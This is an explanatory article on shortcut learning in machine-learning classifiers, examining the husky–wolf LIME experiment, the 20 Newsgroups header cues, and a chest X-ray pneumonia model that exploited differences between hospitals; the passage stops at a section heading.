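# Shortcut Learning Revealed by Explanation Methods: The Husky–Wolf and Hospital Pneumonia Cases

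## What a shortcut is and why ordinary testing misses it

Shortcut learning is a failure in machine learning in which a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answers in its data, and makes mistakes where that feature is missing. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues named the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) and argued that many failures researchers had reported separately were examples of it. The two best-known examples are a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photograph, and a pneumonia model for chest X-rays that did worse on scans from hospitals outside its training data.

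### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an X-ray, to one of several classes. Its developers start with examples, each labeled with the right class. For images, the model is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with up to millions of adjustable numbers that turns pixel values into a probability for each class. A formula called the loss measures how far those probabilities are from the labels. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right class. A wolf photo adds 0.15 bits to the loss if the network gives it a 90% chance of being a wolf, and 3.3 bits if it gives it a 10% chance. For each batch of examples, the training algorithm calculates which small change to each adjustable number would lower the loss, then makes those changes. It repeats this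 many thousands of times.

The labels are the only guidance in this procedure. The label on a photo is the word "wolf", with nothing about ears, muzzle or build, so the model can lower the loss by using any feature of the picture that helps predict the word.

Before training, developers normally set aside a random part of their data and score the finished model on it. This is called an internal test because the examples, though new to the model, come from the same sources as the training data. An external test uses data from a source not used in training, such as another hospital. The score may be accuracy, but medical studies more often report the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

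### An invented example

In an invented example, a collection holds 500 photos of wolves and 500 of huskies, and snow is visible in 475 of the wolf photos and 25 of the husky photos. A rule that labels every animal in snow a wolf and every other animal a husky is right about 475 wolves and 475 huskies, or 95% of the photos. It also scores about 95% on a random held-out part of the collection, because the mix of snow and animals is the same there. But in a place with equal numbers of wolves and huskies, where snow is equally common behind both, the rule scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. If 80% of the photos there show snow, for example, it is right about 80% of the wolves and 20% of the huskies.

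A rule based on the animal itself might be right 90% of the time, wherever the photo comes from. That rule is much better for identifying wolves, but it makes twice as many mistakes on the training data as the shortcut does.

A network that uses both cues still follows the snow when they conflict. Suppose the two rules make their mistakes independently. Snow then favours "wolf" at odds of 19 to 1, and a husky-like animal favours "husky" at 9 to 1, so the combined odds for a husky-like animal in snow are about 2 to 1 for "wolf". Even the best possible use of both cues gives the same answer as snow alone on every photo, so its accuracy also drops to 50%.

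Snow in this example is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the label in the data at hand but has no meaningful connection to what the model is supposed to detect. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a cue and works only while the cue and the label go together. Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation as spurious, however strong it is, if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. If the task were to recognise habitats, snow would be relevant and the animal would be the spurious cue.

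The same survey distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by data collection. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird photos is an accident of collection. More careful sampling would remove the signature's correlation with waterbirds, but even a perfectly representative sample would show waterbirds on water more often than landbirds.

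### How a shortcut differs from overfitting

A good score on the training data is weak evidence that a model will work on other data. A large enough network can memorise a thousand photos, score 100% on them, and do little better than guessing on other photos from the same collection. This is called overfitting. Developers detect it with an internal test on held-out data, where an overfitted model scores much lower than it did on the training data.

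A shortcut leaves no such gap between training and test accuracy, because the held-out photos contain the cue too. Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data they work on. Overfitted rules work only on the training data. Shortcuts also work on an internal test set but fail on data that differ systematically from it. The intended rule works on all three.

In a toy demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the object was. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on the object's shape,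 its position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The researchers point out that no amount of testing on similar pictures can tell these rules apart.

Shortcuts can also mislead developers when they choose between models. Developers typically train several candidates and keep the one that does best on a held-out validation set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) notes that validation data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so the shortcut still looks good at this stage. In the invented example, a developer would choose the snow-based model, which scores 95%, over the animal-based model that works but scores 90%.

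### Why training settles on shortcuts

A network learns a shortcut partly because training minimizes its loss. When the cue predicts the label better than the intended feature does, relying more on the cue lowers that loss.

But predictive power can't fully explain shortcuts, because networks also take them when the intended feature is the better predictor. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, shows birds against water or land. In its training data, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land; in its test data, the split is even. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) stresses that models trained in the usual way rely on the background even though the bird's body completely determines the label.

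The most common further explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules even where more complex ones would also fit. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested the strength of this bias using images that joined a handwritten digit to a photo of a vehicle below it. In one class the digit was always 0 and the vehicle a car; in the other the digit was 1 and the vehicle a truck. Either half was enough, or nearly enough, to solve the task, and a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4%. Yet four standard image networks trained on the joined pictures used only the digit. Their outputs followed the digits when the researchers swapped in random ones, but did not change when the vehicles were randomized.

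A second experiment more closely resembles the use of snow in the husky–wolf case. The data were lists of numbers, and Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. One simple feature predicted the class correctly 95% of the time, while many complex ones did so 100% of the time. The networks used the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data, although networks of the same kind reached 100% once the researchers removed it. The bias toward simple features therefore lowered accuracy even on an internal test. The researchers built these datasets to make the effect visible, and they conjecture that it occurs more widely.

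*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. Larger features are more available. In images of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label 90% of the time, a standard image network relied more on whichever shape was larger. When the larger shape had four times the area of the smaller one, the network favoured it even when its colour was the worse predictor. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photo than animals do, which would help to explain why networks so often rely on snow or water instead of the animal.

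### How far the simplicity account holds

Later work has refined this account. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a trade-off between how many bits it takes to describe a rule and how many extra bits it takes to correct the rule's errors. If the description takes L bits and the corrections take D bits per example, the total for N training examples is L + N × D. An idealised learner ends up with the rule that has the smallest total. It therefore favours simple rules when N is small and shifts to more accurate ones as N grows, because the corrections make up more of the total.

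If the animal rule in the invented wolf example were right 99% of the time instead of 90%, encoding its errors would take about 0.2 fewer bits per photo than encoding the snow rule's errors. If the animal rule itself took 1,000 more bits to describe, its total description would become the shorter one at roughly 4,900 photos, and a larger collection would fix the problem. In the original version, the snow rule is both simpler and more accurate, so adding photos from the same source would never favor the animal rule.

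Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits to which they had added a misleading colour. The dataset size at which real networks switched from one feature to another correlated closely with the predicted size (0.976 across their settings). Some of the images also carried small watermarks, each drawn from a set specific to one source of data. The watermarks were hard to learn but very predictive, and with enough data the networks switched from the digit's shape to the watermarks. A large dataset can therefore remove a crude shortcut but introduce a subtle one. The experiments used features that separate cleanly, which Marty and colleagues concede is rare in real images.

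How common a feature is in the training data matters as well as how simple it is. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show mathematically, for a simplified kind of network, that features shared by most of the training examples are learned faster and keep more influence on the output after training. In the wolf collection, 950 photos fit the snow rule and 50 contradict it, but those 50 may have a disproportionate effect. According to *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), once a network has fully learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it contribute little to further training, and the few counterexamples can be enough to move a capable model beyond it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the joined digits and vehicles and found that networks can attend to the vehicle half after all.

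Simplicity bias is a strong tendency, and its outcome depends on the amount and mix of the data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found it close to optimal for classifying images, so removing it entirely from image models would be a mistake. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports that even models with billions of parameters, trained on vast and varied data, still pick up spurious cues.

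### Clever Hans

The "Clever Hans" of that title was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse got 89% of answers right when it could see the questioner and 6% when large blinders blocked its view. It was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number. Researchers now call a model that gives right answers by a shortcut a "Clever Hans predictor".

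Pfungst found the cue by removing it. The nearest equivalent for a classifier is a test on data where the cue doesn't predict the label. An external test may provide this, but only if the new data happens to lack that correlation. If photos from a second park also showed wolves in snow and huskies without it, the snow rule would again be 95% accurate. Someone who already suspects the snow can also deliberately assemble a test set in which it doesn't predict the label.

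The other approach is to examine how the model arrived at its answer. A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's prediction that a separate method produces afterwards. The most common kind for images is the attribution map, also called a heatmap or saliency map, which marks how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. If a model identifies wolves by the snow around them, an accurate map would highlight the ground rather than the animal. A person would still have to recognise the highlighted region as snow and know that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. With an X-ray, judging whether the highlighted feature is relevant may take a radiologist, or someone who knows how a particular hospital labels its films. When a study reports that an explanation method revealed a shortcut, it is therefore useful to check whether someone found the shortcut from the map, found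 it from a lower score on outside data, or had suspected the cue from the start.

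## A demonstration built on purpose: huskies, wolves and snow

In the husky–wolf case, the researchers knew about the snow before they produced any explanation because they had chosen the training photos to include it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining predictions, in *Why Should I Trust You?* and wanted to see whether its explanations would help people notice a bad model. They needed a model with a known flaw, so they used snow as a planted cue, a spurious cue that experimenters put into training data so that they know what the model relies on.

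### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it works on any classifier, since it uses only the model's outputs. For a photo, it has five steps:

1. A standard image-processing algorithm cuts the photo into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, such as a piece of fur or a stretch of ground.
2. LIME makes many altered copies of the photo, each with a random set of superpixels greyed out.
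3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the class in question, such as "wolf".
4. It gives each copy a closeness score, so that copies similar to the original count for more.
5. It fits a simple formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from which superpixels are visible. The formula has one weight per superpixel, and only a few of the weights may differ from zero.

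The superpixels with the largest positive weights are the explanation. LIME displays those and greys out everything else.

Singh's slides, *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, illustrate the third step with a picture of a dog that seems to be playing a guitar. Inception, an image network trained by Google, gave the original a 0.21 probability of showing a Labrador. The probability was 0.92, 0.001 and 0.34 for three altered copies, each with different patches left visible.

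The formula in step 5 is the one that minimises a weighted squared loss:

loss = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the altered copies z of the original photo x. The list z′ has a 1 for each superpixel visible in z and a 0 for each one greyed out. The classifier's probability for the copy is f(z), and g(z′) is the formula's estimate of it, which is a constant plus the weights of the visible superpixels. The closeness score πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D measures the distance between two pictures and σ sets how fast the score falls with distance. A copy at distance σ counts 37% as much as the original, and one at twice that distance counts about 2% as much.

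The user also sets K, the largest number of superpixels the explanation may contain. Ribeiro and colleagues used 10 for the guitar picture. LIME selects the K superpixels with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero. It then recalculates the weights for those K alone.

Suppose a photo of a wolf has only two superpixels, the animal and the snow. The classifier gives "wolf" a score of 0.90 with both visible, 0.85 with the animal hidden, 0.15 with the snow hidden and 0.10 with both hidden. A linear model with a constant of 0.10, a weight of 0.05 for the animal and a weight fifteen times as large, 0.75, for the snow reproduces all four scores exactly, so the loss is zero.

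The formula fits worse when the model combines the two patches in a less simple way. Suppose the score is 0.90 when both are visible and 0.10 otherwise. No constant and pair of weights can match all four scores. If the four copies count equally, the best fit gives each patch a weight of 0.40, although hiding either one actually lowers the score by 0.80. If the copies instead count according to their closeness to the original, with 1 for the original, 0.5 for each copy with one patch hidden and 0.1 for the copy with both hidden, the weights rise to 0.64. Favouring close copies therefore makes the formula more accurate near this photo and less accurate further away. This is what "local" refers to in LIME's name, and it means that an explanation of one photo may be wrong about the next. In the Data Skeptic podcast interview *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, Ribeiro noted that users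 can measure how badly the formula fits even close to the original, and so learn when an explanation is unreliable.

The method can't show some cues, however good the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photos as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so a selection of patches can't express it. Snow on the ground is far easier to show because it fills patches of its own.

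### The experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues trained the husky–wolf classifier on 20 photos they had chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and turns the total into a probability. Its features came from an early layer of the image network Inception. Such layers mostly respond to colours, edges and textures, which probably made the snow easier to pick up than the shape of a wolf.

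On 60 further photos, the model predicted "wolf" if the photo had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers say they "trained this bad classifier intentionally" to find out whether people could detect the problem.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first looked at ten photos, half of wolves and half of huskies, with the model's predictions. Eight predictions were right, but the model classified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. For the misclassified husky, the explanation showed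 patches of snowy background, with the dog greyed out.

Three independent evaluators read the answers and judged whether each student had identified snow as something the model might be using. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

### What 27 students can show

The rise in mentions of snow is very unlikely to be due to chance. Ribeiro and colleagues published only the totals, not how many students changed their answers. In the least favorable case consistent with those totals, 15 students started mentioning snow and 2 stopped. If each student who changed had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least that uneven would happen about 0.2% of the time.

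The evidence for the drop in trust is weaker. The corresponding figure is 1.6% if seven students lost trust and none gained it, but 9% if ten lost it and three gained it, which would give the same totals.

A bigger problem is that the same students answered before and after seeing the explanations, with no comparison group. Students who get the same questions twice about the same ten pictures will look harder the second time, and may guess that the researchers expect a different answer. A second group that looked at the pictures again without explanations would have shown how large these effects were. They could be large here, since 12 students had thought of snow before seeing any explanations, and both of the model's mistakes suggested it. Seventeen students already distrusted the model at that point, which Ribeiro and colleagues say was because they had seen only ten examples.

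The experiment also didn't include a good model. A useful explanation lowers trust in a classifier that relies on snow without lowering trust in a good one. Maps made of scattered patches might make people warier of any model, and testing only a bad model can't rule this out. Later user studies added comparison groups to address such questions.

Even with these additions, the task would have been easy. The snow was easy to see and name, and these students knew what a spurious correlation was. The result supports the fairly narrow claim that people with some training will usually recognise an obvious, irrelevant cue when they see a map of it. It gives no evidence that LIME can help someone find a shortcut that nobody suspected, because the researchers had planted the snow themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the sample was small and call for more experiments, particularly with real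 services.

### From demonstration to anecdote

Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that the experiment was an attempt to replicate a story machine learning lecturers like to tell, about a military neural network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to recognise the time of day. He didn't know whether the story was true, and according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a collection of its many versions, it probably never happened. The versions differ in the decade, the army, the number of photos and the cue, which may be clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. The story probably came from a conference in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a tank detector might only be distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones, though there is no sign that anyone confirmed this.

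The husky–wolf experiment was a real counterpart to the legend, and people soon began to retell it as an accident too. This started with the team's own presentations. Singh's slides show a row of wolf and husky predictions with the caption "Only 1 mistake!" and, after introducing LIME, show the pictures again with "We've built a great snow detector". This order works well in a talk, but a listener could easily conclude that the result had surprised the team.

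Two reports on a talk that Singh gave in July 2017 do not mention that the researchers had made the model bad on purpose. UCI Applied Innovation, part of the University of California, Irvine, where Singh taught, reported that a student had created the classifier in a few hours, that it "seemed to work—at first", and that it was only recognising snow. A shorter notice, UCI's *Husky or wolf?* (2017), ends at the words "at first" and refers readers elsewhere for the rest.

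Other writers left out that the demonstration was built on purpose. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a June 2017 article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk in which a network trained to tell dogs from wolves "learned incorrectly" to look for snow and grass. It then uses the original paper to correct the account, and jokes that in 25 years students may hear about ecologists who once trained a network to count wolves.

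*Identifying Spurious Correlations and Correcting them with an Explanation-based Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) describes the training photos correctly, but presents the model's mistakes as the evidence from which Ribeiro and colleagues identified the spurious regions. It omits that the team had wanted the model to learn the snow. It does make a fair point about the method, that someone has to find suitable test photos by hand, which would be expensive for other tasks. The most garbled retelling is probably Aveni's *Chihuahua or Muffin?*, a company blog post. It gives the wrong year for the paper, says the researchers stumbled on "something odd" after a promising start, and puts the snow behind the huskies.

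The mistake matters because the accidental version supports two conclusions that the real experiment doesn't. The first is that a classifier trained on an ordinary collection of photos learned to rely on snow. The experiment can't indicate how often that happens, because it used twenty photos chosen so that snow appeared with every wolf and no husky. The second is that LIME revealed something its users didn't know.

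### How reliable the explanations are

The paper omits details needed to repeat the experiment. Van Busschbach (2023) reports lacking the original photos and several of the settings, and so rebuilt the experiment with some changes in *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University. The new photos came from Google Images. The training set had ten wolves in snow and ten huskies without snow, and the test set had five of each. The classifier was again a logistic regression, but it used the pixels' colour values instead of Inception's features. Each photo, at 128 by 128 pixels, supplied 49,152 numbers, and there were only 20 photos to learn from.

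The classifier got seven of the ten test photos right. All the test wolves had snow in the lower half of the picture and none of the huskies did. A rule based only on snow would therefore have got all ten right, so the model had evidently learned something messier.

van Busschbach then ran LIME on three photos. For a wolf in snow, the highlighted patches were mostly snow, along with one of the wolf's legs. The training wolves were all brown and often had some part of the body in that spot, so the leg may have been a second cue. For a husky in snow, which the model took for a wolf, LIME again highlighted snow. For a husky without snow it highlighted nothing at all, because every weight was zero.

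The result was blank because the model predicted "husky" from the lack of a white area at the bottom of the picture, and greying out patches never adds one. Every altered copy was therefore still classified as "husky", so the formula had no differences to fit. Probabilities might have preserved some small differences, but the thesis used the predicted class. Even with probabilities, LIME is poorly suited to explaining a prediction that depends on something being absent, as the "husky" half of the snow rule does, because it works by taking things away.

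The explanations also changed from run to run. The algorithm divided one photo into 72 superpixels, which allow about 5 × 10²¹ combinations of visible and hidden patches, and LIME tried 5,000 of them at random. Changing the random sample or its size changed the map slightly. Painting the hidden patches black instead of grey changed which patch had the highest weight, because the model also reacts to the replacement colour. The snowy area stood out in most versions, and van Busschbach concludes that LIME can reveal a crude bias like this one but is too unstable for subtle biases or serious decisions.

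Some of that instability may be specific to the thesis. It describes weighting each copy by its distance from the original, which, taken literally, would make distant copies count more instead of less. The thesis also had no participants, so it tested the maps but not whether students would respond to them as they did in 2016.

Ribeiro and colleagues had checked LIME's accuracy themselves on text, where it hides words instead of patches. They trained simple classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, and limited them to using at most ten words per review so that the important words were known. LIME found more than 90% of these words on average. This gives some reassurance about short lists of words but little evidence about photos, where someone first has to decide how to divide the picture and what colour to fill the hidden patches with.

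In another test, the researchers planted ten artificial words in the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other; in the test data, it appeared in 10% of both. The researchers then trained pairs of models whose validation accuracy was within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. A simulated user, programmed to distrust any artificial word in an explanation, picked the better model more reliably with LIME than with a simpler method. A human user, unlike the simulated one, would have to work out which words were artificial.

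### An unplanned case in the same paper

Ribeiro and colleagues had a better example of a shortcut that people could recognise, and nobody had planted it. It came from *20 Newsgroups*, a collection of posts from 1990s online discussion groups that researchers had used for years to compare text classifiers. The task was to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, got 94.0% right on an internal test.

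LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The first two come from the headers of the posts. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. People's names also helped distinguish the groups. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that "Keith" appeared in 12% of the atheism posts because of one frequent contributor, while nobody in the Christianity group happened to have that name.

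The internal test did not reveal any of this because the test posts had the same headers. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction for practitioners by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), describes a different classifier that scored 92.4% on the same task. The word "Posting" appeared in almost 20% of its test posts, but in only two posts about Christianity.

With text, it is easy to check an explanation by deleting the words it highlights and running the model again. The blog post *LIME* (2016) does this for a message that the second classifier had given a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME assigned the header words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12, so removing both should have lowered the probability to about 0.31. It did, so two irrelevant words had decided the prediction.

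This case is better evidence that explanations are useful than the snow example. Ribeiro and colleagues note that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that wouldn't work elsewhere. In an earlier study, people who looked through many of a classifier's mistakes on these data still hadn't noticed the problem. A list of influential words made the problem obvious, and a simple count then confirmed it.

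To measure how much the shortcuts hurt accuracy on new data, the researchers built an external test from 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. The original classifier scored 57.3% on them, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also trained a cleaned version after removing by hand many of the features that seemed unlikely to generalize. It scored 88.6% on the internal test, below the original, but 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing by internal score would have favored the model that did worse on new data. The cleaned version still lost almost 20 points on the web pages, so the removed shortcuts can't account for the whole drop. Web pages differ from newsgroup posts in other ways, and the cleaning may have missed some shortcuts.

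Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people without training in machine learning could pick the better of two classifiers. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who needed only a basic knowledge of religion. Each worker saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with up to six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Some workers saw LIME's explanations, and others saw those of a "greedy" method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The posts were chosen either at random or by submodular pick, an algorithm that looks for a set of explanations that together cover as many important words as possible with little repetition. Each version of the test had 100 workers.

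LIME with selected posts did best. According to Singh, 89% of the workers in that group chose the better classifier. The greedy method also worked well, so part of the benefit probably comes from seeing any reasonable list of influential words. The design avoids a weakness of the husky–wolf experiment, because general suspicion doesn't help a person choose between two models. But no group judged the posts and predictions without explanations, so the only baseline is the 50% expected from guessing.

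In a final experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each saw ten posts with ten words apiece and marked the words that the model shouldn't use. The researchers deleted those words from the data and trained the model again. Ten workers produced ten new classifiers in the first round. Five people then worked on each of those, and five more on each of the resulting classifiers, which produced 250 classifiers in the third round. Over the rounds, the classifiers became more accurate on the web pages and their results grew more alike. With selected posts, each chain of three workers removed about 200 words on average in just under 11 minutes of work, and accuracy improved more than with random posts.

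The workers didn't know the web pages existed and judged words only by whether they related to religion. A developer who checked each round against the internal test might well have rejected their changes, since the researchers' own cleaning had lowered the score on that test by more than five points.

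## Comparing hospitals: the pneumonia model

In the best-known medical example, the model used a cue that nobody had planted. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a network trained to read chest X-rays at one hospital would also work at others. They found the shortcut by comparing scores. They made the study's well-known heatmaps afterwards, to explain a different network from the one that detected pneumonia.

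### Three sources of X-rays

The study built on *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), which described a network that detected pneumonia better than the average radiologist. The *CheXNet* X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, a research hospital run by the US government. Zech and colleagues rebuilt the network and collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of care providers in Indiana.

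The share of images labeled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. Much of the difference probably reflects how ill the patients were. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which technicians take to the bedside when a patient is too ill to go to the radiology department. All the Indiana patients were outpatients.

Some of it reflects how the images were labeled from radiologists' written reports. For Mount Sinai, the researchers labeled 405 reports by hand and trained a program to label the rest. They counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. An earlier version of the paper, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), gives the program's accuracy on 122 held-out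 reports. The program found 34 of the 41 reports that were positive for pneumonia and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 81.

The researchers trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They kept a fifth of the patients at each of these hospitals for testing, and used the Indiana images only for external testing. The table shows the AUCs, with internal tests in bold.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
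|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | **0.750** | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | **0.802** | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | **0.931** | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did significantly worse at the other hospital than at their own, but neither did significantly worse in Indiana. The joint model's score fell significantly, from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana. External performance was therefore significantly worse in three of the five comparisons.

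The joint model's 0.931 is also odd because it is much higher than the same model's scores on each hospital's test images alone, 0.733 and 0.805. The single-hospital models had scored 0.750 and 0.802 on those images, so training on both hospitals hardly changed how well the network ranked patients within each one. The improvement appeared only when the researchers mixed the two hospitals' images for testing.

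### Why knowing the hospital is enough

Suppose a model ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. The AUC is based on pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking. Call the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai *p*, and the share of pneumonia-free images that come from NIH *q*. The model ranks a pair correctly if the first image is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, which has probability *pq*. If both are from the same hospital, the scores tie. So

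AUC = pq + ½[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] = (p + q) / 2

The pooled test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the prevalences above, about 2,870 of the Mount Sinai images and 265 of the NIH images showed pneumonia. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 92% of the images with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 80% of those without it. A classifier that labeled every Mount Sinai image as pneumonia and every NIH image as pneumonia-free would have an AUC equal to the average of these two figures, 0.86.

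After an outside review of their analysis, Zech and colleagues ran this hospital-only model and got 0.861. That is higher than any of the trained networks scored within a single hospital, and almost equal to the 0.862 that the Mount Sinai model scored by analyzing the pooled images.

The same arithmetic explains the joint model's 0.931. About 18% of the pairs in the pooled test compare two Mount Sinai patients, 7% compare two NIH patients, and 75% compare patients from different hospitals. Given its scores within each hospital, the model must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly. A model that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would do equally well on those pairs.

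On the cross-hospital pairs, the corresponding figures are only 89% for the model trained on Mount Sinai alone and 79% for the one trained on NIH alone, neither of which could have learned that prevalence differed between the two hospitals. Pneumonia might have been easier to see at Mount Sinai, where the patients were sicker, but this would help any model on these pairs.

Ordinary training rewards a network for learning this difference, because the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are right, and the right probability depends on the prevalence as well as on the lungs. The odds of pneumonia were about 0.52 to 1 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 to 1 at NIH, a 43-fold difference. A shadow on the lung that is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without would therefore raise the probability of pneumonia to 72% at Mount Sinai but only 6% at NIH. In *Prevalence calibration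 as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) say that in shortcut learning generally, training matches the predictions for each group to the disease's prevalence in that group unless something prevents it.

Those probabilities are correct for these two hospitals, and a doctor would also consider that a third of a ward's patients have pneumonia. But a network can't have learned the prevalence at a hospital that wasn't in its training data. The pooled AUC also gives a false idea of how well the network detects pneumonia from the lungs, even at the hospitals that supplied that data.

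This is clearest in the false alarms. For each test, Zech and colleagues set the threshold so that the model caught 95% of the pneumonia cases. The model then flagged 29% of the patients without pneumonia in the pooled images, 55% at Mount Sinai alone, 77% at NIH alone, and 77% in Indiana.

The pooled figure can be lower than both because Mount Sinai had most of the pneumonia cases. If the model ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, the pooled threshold would flag everyone at Mount Sinai and still miss about three in five NIH cases.

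### Changing the prevalence on purpose

The pooled data came from two hospitals with different pneumonia prevalences. To separate the effect of combining hospitals from the effect of this difference in prevalence, Zech and colleagues built five new datasets from the same two hospitals. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, and the same prevalence among men and women. The datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

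| Dataset | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai mild | 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| NIH mild | 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| NIH severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is the study's strongest causal evidence. A network could recognise the hospital equally easily in all five datasets, but this helped it predict pneumonia only when the hospitals' prevalences differed. With equal prevalences, the internal and Indiana scores were almost the same. As the prevalences moved apart in either direction, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell below the balanced model's.

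The internal test sets had the same skew as the training data, so ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76 in the two severe datasets and 0.5 in the balanced one. A model that ranked all patients from the high-prevalence hospital first, and ranked patients within each hospital as well as the balanced model did, would have an AUC of about 0.87 on either severe dataset, close to the actual values of 0.899 and 0.849.

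The evidence that the shortcut made the models worse in Indiana is less certain. All four skewed models scored lower in Indiana than the balanced one, but the 95% confidence intervals are wide. They run from 0.552 to 0.730 for the most skewed Mount Sinai model and from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one. Zech and colleagues compared each model's internal score with its own Indiana score, but did not test the Indiana scores against each other. If the two results were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time. Both models were tested on the same Indiana images, so a paired test might be more conclusive.

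The skewed models also learned from a narrower range of cases. In the severe datasets, about 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia patients came from one hospital. That could lower a model's scores in Indiana even if its predictions didn't depend on the hospital, although it wouldn't explain why the internal scores went up.

### The network that named the hospital

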